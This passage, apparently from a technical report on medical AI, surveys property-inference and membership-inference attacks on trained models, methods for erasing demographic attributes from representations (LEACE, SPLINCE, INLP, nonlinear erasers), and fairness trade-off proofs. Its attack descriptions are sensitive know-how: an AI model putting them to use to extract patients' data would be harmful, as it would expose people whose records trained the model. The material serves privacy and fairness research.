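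The curious hospital trains about 100 imitation models, half on data with the property in question and half on data without it. It sends them all the same few hundred queries and trains a classifier to recognise the property from their answers. It then sends those queries to the real model and runs the classifier on its answers. The attack worked even when the training data had no gender column and gender had almost no correlation with length of stay, so deleting the attribute doesn't protect the group totals either. However, the attacker needs similar data to train the imitation models.

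Simply counting attributes in a language model's output can reveal the demographics of its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors. They had the models continue openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and counted how many of the invented patients were women. This worked very well when the models had been trained on both the patients' messages and the doctors' replies. When a model had been trained to write only the replies, comparing its word frequencies with those of imitation models worked better.

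Differential privacy, the standard protection for individuals, limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* that it does little to hide the share of women in the training data, because that share depends on thousands of records. They instead further trained finished models to generate women and men in a chosen ratio, so that counting them in the outputs doesn't reveal the ratio in the training data.

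### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference works because a model tends to fit the examples it has seen better than new ones. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes a study by Knolle and co-authors that tested such attacks on models for seven medical datasets. The attacks failed for much of the data but identified some patients with almost 100% certainty. Earlier assessments had reported only the average risk, so they did not show how high the risk was for some patients. Patients from groups that were rare in the data were especially easy to identify.

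Researchers disagree about how much harm membership inference does. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that membership in the training data can itself reveal a diagnosis, for example if every patient in it had cancer. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not enough to establish a privacy risk, particularly with de-identified data. The attacker usually needs to have the patient's record already, and the attack would be much more worrying if it worked with less information.

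*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) offers some evidence that the exact record may not be necessary. Including a patient's old records in training also shifted the model's predictions on that patient's later, unseen records, even for some patients whose health had changed. The authors are therefore more concerned about misdiagnosis than privacy attacks.

### Does stronger encoding mean greater exposure?

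In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari tested the plausible idea that patients are easier to pick out as members of the training data when a model strongly encodes their sex, race and age. They took embeddings of chest X-rays from three frozen models: RAD-DINO, which specialises in radiology; BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text; and DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. They then trained small classifiers, called heads, on each model's embeddings to detect disease.

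Each configuration had 200 heads, and each head learned from a random half of 10,500 patients. Every patient was therefore in the training data of 100 heads and absent from that of the other 100. For each X-ray, the researchers recorded how confidently each head assigned the correct labels and compared the two sets of heads:

membership AUROC = Φ[(μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that confidence among the heads whose training data included the patient ("in") and those whose data did not ("out"). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 3 and 2 and both variances are 1, the result is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. A patient's risk was the highest value for any of their X-rays.

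Askari and Golnari measured each patient's encoding as the probability that a linear probe gave to the patient's true group, adjusted for group size. They calculated the correlation between encoding and membership risk, controlling for factors such as the number of X-rays and how unusual the patient's embeddings were. They counted an association as equivalent to zero only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation lay between −0.1 and 0.1 and encoding explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. This is a stricter test than finding no significant correlation, which could just mean the sample was too small.

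All 72 correlations on CheXpert passed, and none was larger than 0.035 in either direction. On the other dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, 22 of 28 passed. The other six all involved age in the larger heads after full training, where stronger encoding was associated with lower risk.

Some of these results were almost inevitable. In RAD-DINO, the probe's AUROC for sex was 1.00 to two decimal places, which leaves little real variation between patients to correlate with anything. But the result was the same for race in BiomedCLIP, where the AUROC was 0.68. The 72 tests are also not independent, because they reuse the same patients and embeddings.

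The size of the head and the length of its training made a much bigger difference, as these results for RAD-DINO on CheXpert show:

| Head | Passes through the data | Disease AUROC | Membership AUROC | Patients with a risk of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Network with 8 hidden units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
| Network with 64 hidden units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
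| Network with 512 hidden units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Network with 512 hidden units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

For the largest head, the last 25 training passes did not improve diagnosis but put most patients at high risk. However, shorter training lowered the disease AUROC by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP on the NIH data.

Patients with many findings or unusual embeddings were at greater risk, but these characteristics did not explain most of the differences between patients. Patients with more X-rays also seemed more exposed, but largely because each patient was scored by their highest value, and more X-rays give more chances of a high one.

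### Erasing the attributes did not hide the patients

In the erasure experiment described earlier, Askari and Golnari also found that removing the linear demographic information barely changed membership risk. With RAD-DINO, membership AUROC went from 0.694 to 0.695 for the linear head and from 0.907 to 0.913 for the largest network. With BiomedCLIP, it stayed at 0.568 for the linear head and went from 0.698 to 0.700 for the network.

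The same erasure narrowed the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40. It also reduced the gap for those aged 40 to 60, from 8.6 to 3.5 points in BiomedCLIP and from 6.9 to 5.1 points in RAD-DINO. But in BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients did not clearly change.

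The erasure was far from complete, since a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.994. The experiment shows that removing linear demographic information does not reduce membership risk, but not what removing all of it would do. The other evidence comes from small heads on frozen embeddings and only two datasets. A whole network trained on patients' scans has many more weights with which to memorise them, so the relationship might be different there.

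"Exposure" in the paper's title also refers only to membership, meaning whether a person's record was in the training data. When embeddings are shared, the main risk is that recipients can infer the demographic attributes encoded in them. A hospital that shares embeddings and also offers predictions to outsiders has to check both risks.

Making a model fairer can create a new way to attack it. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing membership and attribute attacks worked less well on classifiers trained to treat groups more equally. But the fairness training shifted scores differently for people in the training data than for other people. Attackers who could compare the outputs of the original and fairer models could use that difference to make their attacks more effective. Withdrawing the original model would help only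 against attackers who had not already saved its outputs.

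## Methods that erase the attribute from a representation

A hospital that wants to share Z, or to stop its predictions from depending on the group, can first try to erase the group information from Z. The methods differ mainly in which classifiers they are certain to prevent from recovering the group. Adversarial training does this for one particular classifier, LEACE and SPLINCE do it for all linear classifiers trained in the usual way, and the newest nonlinear methods aim to do it for every classifier.

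### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, described earlier, trains a network to detect disease while making an adversary fail to predict the group. Both classifiers read Z, so they share the layers that compute it. Call the disease classifier's loss L_Y and the adversary's loss L_A. Training adjusts the adversary to lower L_A, but it adjusts the shared layers to lower

L_Y − λ × L_A

so the shared layers improve when the adversary does badly. The number λ sets how much disease accuracy the hospital is willing to give up for this.

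Gradient reversal trains the adversary and the shared layers in the same update. Training works backwards from each loss to find how every weight should change. Where the adversary joins the shared layers, gradient reversal multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The adversary's own weights are therefore updated to improve its guesses, while the reversed gradient pushes the shared weights to make those guesses worse.

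An adversary can fail even when Z still contains all the information needed to predict the attribute. Suppose one entry of Z is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, and the adversary has learned this rule. If an update flips the sign of that entry, the adversary is wrong about every patient, but a new probe would quickly learn the reversed rule. The adversary's failure is evidence only about that classifier at that point in training, which is why Elazar and Goldberg could still recover race and gender with new classifiers of the same design.

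### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and co-authors introduced in 2020, works on a network that has already been through training. It is the removal procedure from the original amnesic probing experiments: train a linear probe, remove the direction it relied on, and repeat until no probe beats guessing. If the probe's weights form a vector w, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, write the removal as

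z′ = z − [(w·z) / (w·w)] × w

After this step, w·z′ is zero for every patient, so the probe gives them all the same score. Another probe may still detect the attribute in a different direction, so the method repeats the step.

A two-entry version of the hospital's Z shows what can go wrong. The first entry is the disease label (0 or 1) and the second is the group label, each plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best least-squares probe for the group mostly uses the second entry, but gives the disease entry about 0.165 times as much weight because sick patients are more likely to be in group 1.

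Removing that direction leaves one number per patient, the disease entry minus 0.165 times the group entry. Its average is 0.20 in group 0 and 0.34 in group 1, so a second probe can still do better than guessing. A second round would remove this number too, leaving every patient with the same Z and no disease information.

### From equal averages to LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repetition by proving that three conditions are equivalent: the groups have the same average Z, Z has zero covariance with the attribute, and no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant prediction does.

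The first two are equivalent by simple algebra. Let p be the share of patients in group 1, and let m₀ and m₁ be the groups' average Zs. Then

Cov(Z, A) = E[ZA] − E[Z] × E[A] = p × m₁ − p × [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero exactly when m₀ = m₁.

Next, suppose Z has the same average in both groups. Any linear score w·Z + b then has the same average in both groups too. With a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression uses, replacing every score in a group with the group's average never increases the average loss. Since that average is the same for both groups, a constant score does at least as well as any linear classifier.

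To prove the converse, we start with a logistic regression that gives every patient the probability p. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − A)Z], which equals −Cov(Z, A). If the covariance is not zero, a small step in the direction of Cov(Z, A) lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant prediction.

The proof applies to a classifier's loss but not to its accuracy. Suppose three members of group 0 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three members of group 1 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but guessing group 1 for every positive value and group 0 for every negative one is right four times out of six. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best weight here is zero.

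LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the covariance zero while changing Z as little as possible on average. Write c for Cov(Z, A), Σ for the covariance matrix of Z and μ for its average. The formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺QW(z − μ)

W whitens the data, making its entries uncorrelated and equal in variance. Q keeps only the part along the whitened covariance Wc, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE then subtracts the result from z.

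With two groups and an invertible Σ, W is Σ^(−1/2) and Q is (Wc)(Wc)ᵀ / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c). Substituting these gives

r(z) = z − t(z) × c, where t(z) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Since t(z) is a single number, LEACE always subtracts a multiple of c. The numerator of t(z) is the least-squares estimate of the patient's group, measured from the average. Residualisation also subtracts a multiple of c, but it requires each patient's group label. LEACE uses group labels only to calculate c, so the hospital can apply it to new patients whose group it doesn't know.

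### The two-entry case

Half the patients are in each group, and the disease rates are 20% and 50%. The covariance of the disease entry with the group is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.075. For the group entry, it is the variance of the group label, 0.25. So c = (0.075, 0.25), and erasing the group also changes the disease entry. This is what happens to a patient from each category whose noise is zero:

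| Patient | Z before | Z after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, healthy | (0, 0) | (0.16, 0.53) |
| Group 0, sick | (1, 0) | (1.11, 0.37) |
| Group 1, healthy | (0, 1) | (−0.13, 0.58) |
| Group 1, sick | (1, 1) | (0.83, 0.42) |

The average is now (0.35, 0.50) in both groups. All the new points lie on a line, so again only one number per patient remains. This time the number is the disease entry minus 0.3 times the group entry, which does not change when a patient moves along c (0.075 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0). It averages 0.2 in both groups, so one step is enough. INLP needed a second step because the direction that best predicts the group differs from the direction of the covariance.

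Erasing the attribute also removes some of the disease signal. Before erasure, a sick patient in group 1 differed from a healthy patient in group 0 by 1 on the disease entry, but on the remaining number they differ by only 0.7. The AUROC for disease falls from 0.92 with the disease entry alone to 0.88 with the remaining number.

If the disease were equally common across groups, the first entry of c would be zero, and LEACE would replace the group entry with its average and leave the disease entry unchanged. He and colleagues generalize this point by splitting c into two parts. One part comes from differences between groups among people with the same true label, and the other exists only because the label is associated with the attribute. The 0.075 belongs entirely to the second part.

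LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase part of speech, with 18 classes, from BERT's 768-dimensional representations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and probes could still predict part of speech better than chance.

The guarantee holds only on the data used to calculate c and Σ, and the error on new people grows with the ratio of entries in Z to people in those data. It also covers only linear classifiers. On new photographs of celebrities, He and colleagues found that linear classifiers reached an average AUROC of about 0.55 after LEACE, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

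### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE doesn't use the disease labels, so it can't give the disease signal priority over anything else in Z. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), which does. Its matrix P has to satisfy two conditions:

P × Cov(Z, A) = 0 and P × Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, Y)

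Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes Z least. No such matrix exists if the two covariances point in the same direction, since P can't both delete and preserve that direction.

In the two-entry case, the disease entry has a covariance of 0.2275 with the disease label. SPLINCE preserves this covariance, while LEACE lowers it to about 0.195. But both methods leave the same single number per patient and differ only in how they spread it across the two entries. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, a new linear classifier trained on the erased data without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after LEACE as after SPLINCE. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the results for retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009.

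SPLINCE can therefore help when the classifier stays frozen, as it usually does in a large language model, or when retraining uses regularisation. Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case with sentences about professions. They wanted Llama models to ignore stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, but still use factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one. A factor of 1 means no effect.

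| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLINCE | Factual gender: original, LEACE, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLINCE both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction. SPLINCE kept a stronger effect of factual gender than LEACE in all three models, and did better than the neuron ablations described earlier. But it exaggerated the original effect of factual gender in the Llama 2 models and weakened it in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, possibly because it prioritises preserving the task covariance over keeping the overall change small.

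### Nonlinear erasure

Iskander and colleagues showed how much linear methods can miss. They used GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, and trained new classifiers to tell words with male associations from words with female ones:

| Method | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
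| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

RLACE trains a linear projection against a linear adversary, and kernelized concept erasure is its nonlinear version. IGBP, which was introduced in the same paper as this comparison, is similar to INLP but uses small neural networks as probes. In each round, it moves every representation towards the current probe's decision boundary. IGBP did much better than the other methods, but the attribute could still be predicted with 69.9% accuracy, well above chance.

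Kernelized erasure performed poorly even though it is nonlinear. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such methods compute one fixed set of nonlinear features and erase the attribute linearly from those. A classifier that applies a different nonlinear function can still detect the attribute.

Obliviator uses HSIC to measure dependence. It makes the new representation less dependent on the attribute while keeping it highly dependent on the original representation and, if available, the task labels. Because these aims conflict, Obliviator works in many small rounds and trains a new encoder in each.

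The strongest results so far come from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their method trains an encoder that turns Z into a new representation Z′, and a decoder that rebuilds Z from Z′ and the attribute. Training minimises

‖Z − decoder(Z′, A)‖² + λ × HSIC(Z′, A)

The decoder receives A separately, so Z′ does not have to contain it. The first term penalises losing any other information, and the second penalises any dependence between Z′ and A.

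If training succeeded perfectly, Z′ would be independent of A, so no classifier could predict the group from it. Z′ and A together would also be enough to rebuild Z, so Z′ would lack only the information that A supplies. Simai and colleagues prove that no function of Z that is independent of A could then contain more information about Z than Z′ does.

The team tested the method, which doesn't use profession labels, on short biographies by erasing gender and then predicting people's professions. With BERT, classifiers trained after the erasure predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which the team treats as chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator predicted profession with about 61% accuracy when it used profession labels and 56% when it didn't.

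Simai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reconstruction term. HSIC depends on the choice of kernel and the scale of the data, so keeping it high does not necessarily preserve the most information. Their method's advantage also held for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama, but the erasure was less complete for Llama, where gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy at the setting they highlight.

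The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal. A low HSIC on a finite sample doesn't prove independence, and the team still had to check the results with new probes. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false in the hospital because the disease is more common in group 1.

Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method could prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without damaging Z, unless someone knew in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encoded in Z like an encrypted message. The newer results show that nonlinear erasure can work much better than it did in 2023, but they don't refute this conjecture.

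### Kumar, Tan and Sharma's objection

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that methods guided by a probe can fail to remove the attribute and can also destroy the features the task needs. They consider a case that should favour the probe, where the representation Z has separate entries for the task and the attribute, and the attribute entries alone identify everyone's group perfectly. They prove that the probe can still give weight to the task entries.

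This happens because common training methods favour a wide margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest patient. Suppose that patients near the boundary have a group entry of +1 or −1 and a disease entry equal to it, while other patients have a group entry of +3 or −3 and a disease entry of ±1 with the opposite sign. A probe that uses only the group entry and a probe that weights both entries equally would each classify every patient correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41, so training favours the second.

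INLP then removes this tilted direction. The first round mixes disease and group information, and later rounds can shrink Z until nothing useful remains. Adversarial training has a related problem. Two encoders can leave the adversary equally inaccurate, but the one that still uses group information may separate sick from healthy patients by a wider margin, so training may produce that encoder.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the attribute, which a good method should leave unchanged. In one experiment, the classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the attribute was the sentence's length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when the labels for number words and length were more strongly correlated. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In one case, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing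 a sentence's length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points.

On two sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the networks' dependence on gender or race, and INLP lowered accuracy to below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded from these drops in accuracy that the original classifiers used the attribute. The method's control with random directions would probably not reveal the error, because a random direction rarely coincides with a task feature.

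Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based methods will fail in similar ways. Researchers can use the newer methods to check which parts of the argument depend on the probe.

INLP and RLACE use a probe to choose what to remove, but LEACE and SPLINCE do not. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classifies the first two as predictive methods and the other two as covariance-based. LEACE also makes a least-squares estimate of each patient's group, but the estimate only determines how far the patient's representation moves. The covariance sets the direction, so a wide margin can't change it.

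Removal can take many rounds, but LEACE and SPLINCE need only one, and with two groups they remove a single dimension. This prevents the gradual collapse that repeated removal can cause, but task information can still be lost. If Z encoded the group only through the disease, c would point along the disease direction, so LEACE would delete the linear disease signal in one step and SPLINCE would have no solution.

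LEACE and SPLINCE prevent linear classifiers from recovering the attribute on the data used to fit the two methods, but nonlinear classifiers may still recover it.

**Task features correlate with the attribute.** Changing the erasure method does not remove this problem. In the two-entry case, a classifier that read only the disease entry would give sick patients in both groups the same score, apart from noise. After LEACE, the same classifier gives the typical sick patient a score of 1.11 in group 0 and 0.83 in group 1. The classifier now depends on the group, so LEACE fails the test Kumar and colleagues propose. SPLINCE also fails, with scores of 1.24 and 0.90. Both methods would pass if the disease were equally common in the two groups.

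A simulation by Simai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They generated data from three hidden factors and varied how strongly one of them correlated with the attribute. Their method kept prediction of the attribute at chance at every level of correlation and preserved the two unrelated factors almost perfectly. The correlated factor became harder to recover as its correlation with the attribute grew.

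The two sides of the dispute have different goals. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that the attribute causes and keep task features that merely correlate with it. Linear erasure requires that nothing in Z predict the group linearly, but a disease feature does predict it when prevalence differs between groups. Their theorems are a good argument against INLP and adversarial training, but even a perfect eraser would remove correlated task information. One alternative is a version of LEACE that equalises the groups' average representations only among people with the same true label.

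### Erased activations, unchanged weights

INLP, LEACE, SPLINCE and the nonlinear erasers change activations but not the weights that compute Z. The network still encodes the group for every new scan, so anyone who can run it without the eraser can get the original Z.

The hospital can also merge a linear eraser into the next layer's weights. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix V, then V(Pz + b) = (VP)z + Vb, so the hospital can replace V with VP and add the constant Vb. The scores are exactly the same as with a separate eraser, but the network again produces the unerased Z, and a partner clinic that received Z could still work out the group.

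Later layers can also make the attribute linearly decodable again. In the earlier example of two entries that match in group 1 and differ in group 0, both groups have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing. A few neurons in the next layer can compare the entries and produce a number from which a linear probe can easily predict the group. In a language model, if gender is erased from one word's vector, attention heads can also copy it back from other words.

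Belrose and colleagues use **concept scrubbing**, which applies LEACE at every layer. It calculates an eraser for the first layer, applies it, passes the erased activations to the next layer and repeats. Erasers that were all calculated from the original network may not work together, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive.

Scrubbing was tested by erasing part of speech from Llama and Pythia language models. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model relied on part-of-speech information. A cruder linear method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24, which suggests that it also damaged other features. The experiment does not show that scrubbing works as well for gender or race.

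Retraining the weights downstream of the eraser can undo some of the reduction in bias. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, the typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. They also warn that a network trained with erasers in place might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

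Adversarial training and the sparse corrections to BERT described earlier change the network's weights, but they target only the representation that the training penalises. In the experiment on hospital notes, race remained about as easy to recover from a vector that the training had not targeted.

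## What complete removal does to accuracy and fairness

Even if one of these erasers worked perfectly, so that no classifier could recover the group from Z, the hospital's predictions could become less accurate and, by some criteria, less fair. How much worse they get depends mainly on the prevalence gap and on whether the eraser makes the groups look identical overall or only among people with the same diagnosis.

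### Two kinds of invariance

**Marginal invariance** means that Z has the same distribution in every group. **Class-conditional invariance** means that, among people with the same true label, Z has the same distribution in every group. Parikh and colleagues show that each guarantees one of the fairness criteria from the start of the report.

Let S be the set of all representations that lead the model to flag a patient. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, then

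Pr(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = Pr(Z ∈ S | A = 1)

The two sides are the groups' flag rates, so marginal invariance implies demographic parity. This holds for any final layer and any threshold, as long as neither depends on the group.

Under class-conditional invariance, the same step works separately for sick and healthy patients:

Pr(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 0) = Pr(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 1)

This means that the true-positive rates are equal (y = 1) and the false-positive rates are equal (y = 0), which together give equalized odds.

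A model can flag 35% of each group at one threshold even if its representation Z and its scores differ greatly between the groups. A hospital that cares only about flagging each group at the same rate therefore doesn't need an invariant Z.

### The cost of equal flag rates

If disease is more common in one group, a model that flags both groups equally often has to make mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that such a model's error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

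Let f be the share of patients the model flags in each group, π₀ and π₁ the groups' prevalences, and e₀ and e₁ their error rates. In any group, the flagged share exceeds the prevalence by the share of false alarms minus the share of missed cases. That difference can't be larger than the two kinds of error added together, so |f − π₀| ≤ e₀ and |f − π₁| ≤ e₁. Adding these gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |f − π₀| + |f − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

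For the hospital, the error rates must sum to at least 0.50 − 0.20, or 30 percentage points. A model that knew every patient's diagnosis could reach this minimum in several ways:

| Share flagged in each group | Errors per 100 patients in group 0 | Errors per 100 patients in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 30 missed cases |
| 35% | 15 false alarms | 15 missed cases |
| 50% | 30 false alarms | none |

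When the model flags 35% of each group, it flags all 200 sick patients and 150 healthy ones in group 0, but only 350 of the 500 sick patients in group 1. The true-positive rate is therefore 100% in group 0 and 70% in group 1.

At least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. Overall accuracy can still be high, because the bound doesn't depend on group size. If group 1 made up 2% of patients and the model flagged 20% of each group, the overall error rate could be 0.6% even though the model misclassified 30% of group 1.

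The bound is a minimum, and the actual error can be much higher. On Dutch census data with a prevalence gap of about 0.30, the error rates of Parikh and colleagues' marginally aligned models summed to 0.70.

### Why the criteria conflict

Applying both kinds of invariance at once does not solve the problem. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that a representation with both has no information about the label when prevalences differ. Under class-conditional invariance, sick patients have one distribution of Z, call it D₁, and healthy patients have another, D₀, whatever their group. A group with prevalence π then has the overall distribution

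D₀ + π × (D₁ − D₀)

The hospital's two groups therefore differ by 0.3 × (D₁ − D₀). Marginal invariance requires this difference to be zero, so D₁ and D₀ must be the same, and Z can no longer distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

Calibration by group conflicts with both kinds. A calibrated score must average 0.2 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, so its distribution can't be the same in both. Now suppose the score has the same distribution among sick patients in both groups, with average m₁, and likewise among healthy patients, with average m₀. Calibration then requires

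0.2 = 0.2 × m₁ + 0.8 × m₀ and 0.5 = 0.5 × m₁ + 0.5 × m₀

The only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is a perfect score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published this incompatibility result in 2017, shortly after a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been labelled high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the score was calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

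Calibration conflicts with equalized odds across the whole distribution of scores, but a calibrated model can still satisfy equalized odds at a particular threshold. The earlier hospital model with a group weight did so at a threshold of 50%.

Smola and Smola also calculate how much unfairness a useful decision has to allow. Call the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates the equalized-odds gap. Then, in each group,

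parity gap + equalized-odds gap ≥ prevalence gap × |true-positive rate − false-positive rate|

The hospital model that based its predictions only on the finding satisfied equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Its parity gap was 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, the smallest possible for a model with those rates. To halve that gap without violating equalized odds, the model would have to become half as good at separating the sick from the healthy, for example by ignoring the scans of a random half of patients.

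Smola and Smola tested three established methods for learning fair representations, including adversarial training, on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most of the results fell well short of the theoretical limit, so the methods gave up more predictive information than they had to.

### Tests on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two tasks from CheXpert, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The protected attribute was sex or race, except in a dataset of US communities, where it was racial make-up. To widen the prevalence gaps, they discarded half the positive cases from the group with the lower prevalence. In the Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation, 20% of the remaining women and 62% of the men had such an occupation.

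The main method, fair normalizing flows, estimates each group's data distribution and learns a transformation that makes the distributions match. The team then trained several linear and nonlinear probes on the transformed data and recorded the best probe's AUROC.

On the Dutch data, marginal alignment lowered the probe's AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52 and the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01. But it also raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUROC for occupation from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional alignment kept the AUROC for occupation at 0.89 but lowered the probe's AUROC for sex only to 0.68. That is about what a prevalence gap of 42 points implies, since a person's true occupation level alone would give an AUROC of 0.71 for sex.

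Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary model, marginal alignment and class-conditional alignment, in that order:

| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census, occupation | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| US communities, violent crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
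| Taiwan, credit default | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| CheXpert, edema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| CheXpert, cardiomegaly | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

Marginal alignment nearly eliminated the parity gap in every task. It widened the equalized-odds gap in four of them but narrowed it for COMPAS and the two X-ray tasks. Class-conditional alignment narrowed the equalized-odds gap in every task except the one using the communities data, where there were only 400 test cases and results varied a lot from run to run.

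The tabular results for class-conditional alignment are less certain because the paper's averages don't match the individual training runs it lists. For Adult, the individual runs have equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, but the reported average is 0.08. For the Dutch data, the runs have gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, and the reported average is 0.03. If the individual results are right, class-conditional alignment made both gaps wider than in the ordinary model. The X-ray results don't have this inconsistency.

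Fairness gaps also depend on the threshold. With marginal alignment, the equalized-odds gap on Adult was 0.40 at the threshold the team had chosen on validation data, but 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5, where the model flagged very few people. On the Dutch data, the gap was large at both thresholds.

### Calibration, severity and changing populations

Both kinds of alignment made calibration worse, as the proofs predict. For edema, the ordinary network's scores were right on average for women and 1.3 percentage points too low for men. After marginal alignment, they were 6.9 points too high for women and 3.2 too low for men. After class-conditional alignment, they were 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 too low for men.

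Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences between groups in how ill patients are. Suppose sick patients in group 1 tend to come to the hospital later, with more advanced disease. Since Z must have the same distribution among sick patients in both groups, the network has to give a severe case in group 1 the same representation as a milder one in group 0. A doctor who used Z or the score to decide whom to treat first would underestimate the urgency of cases in group 1.

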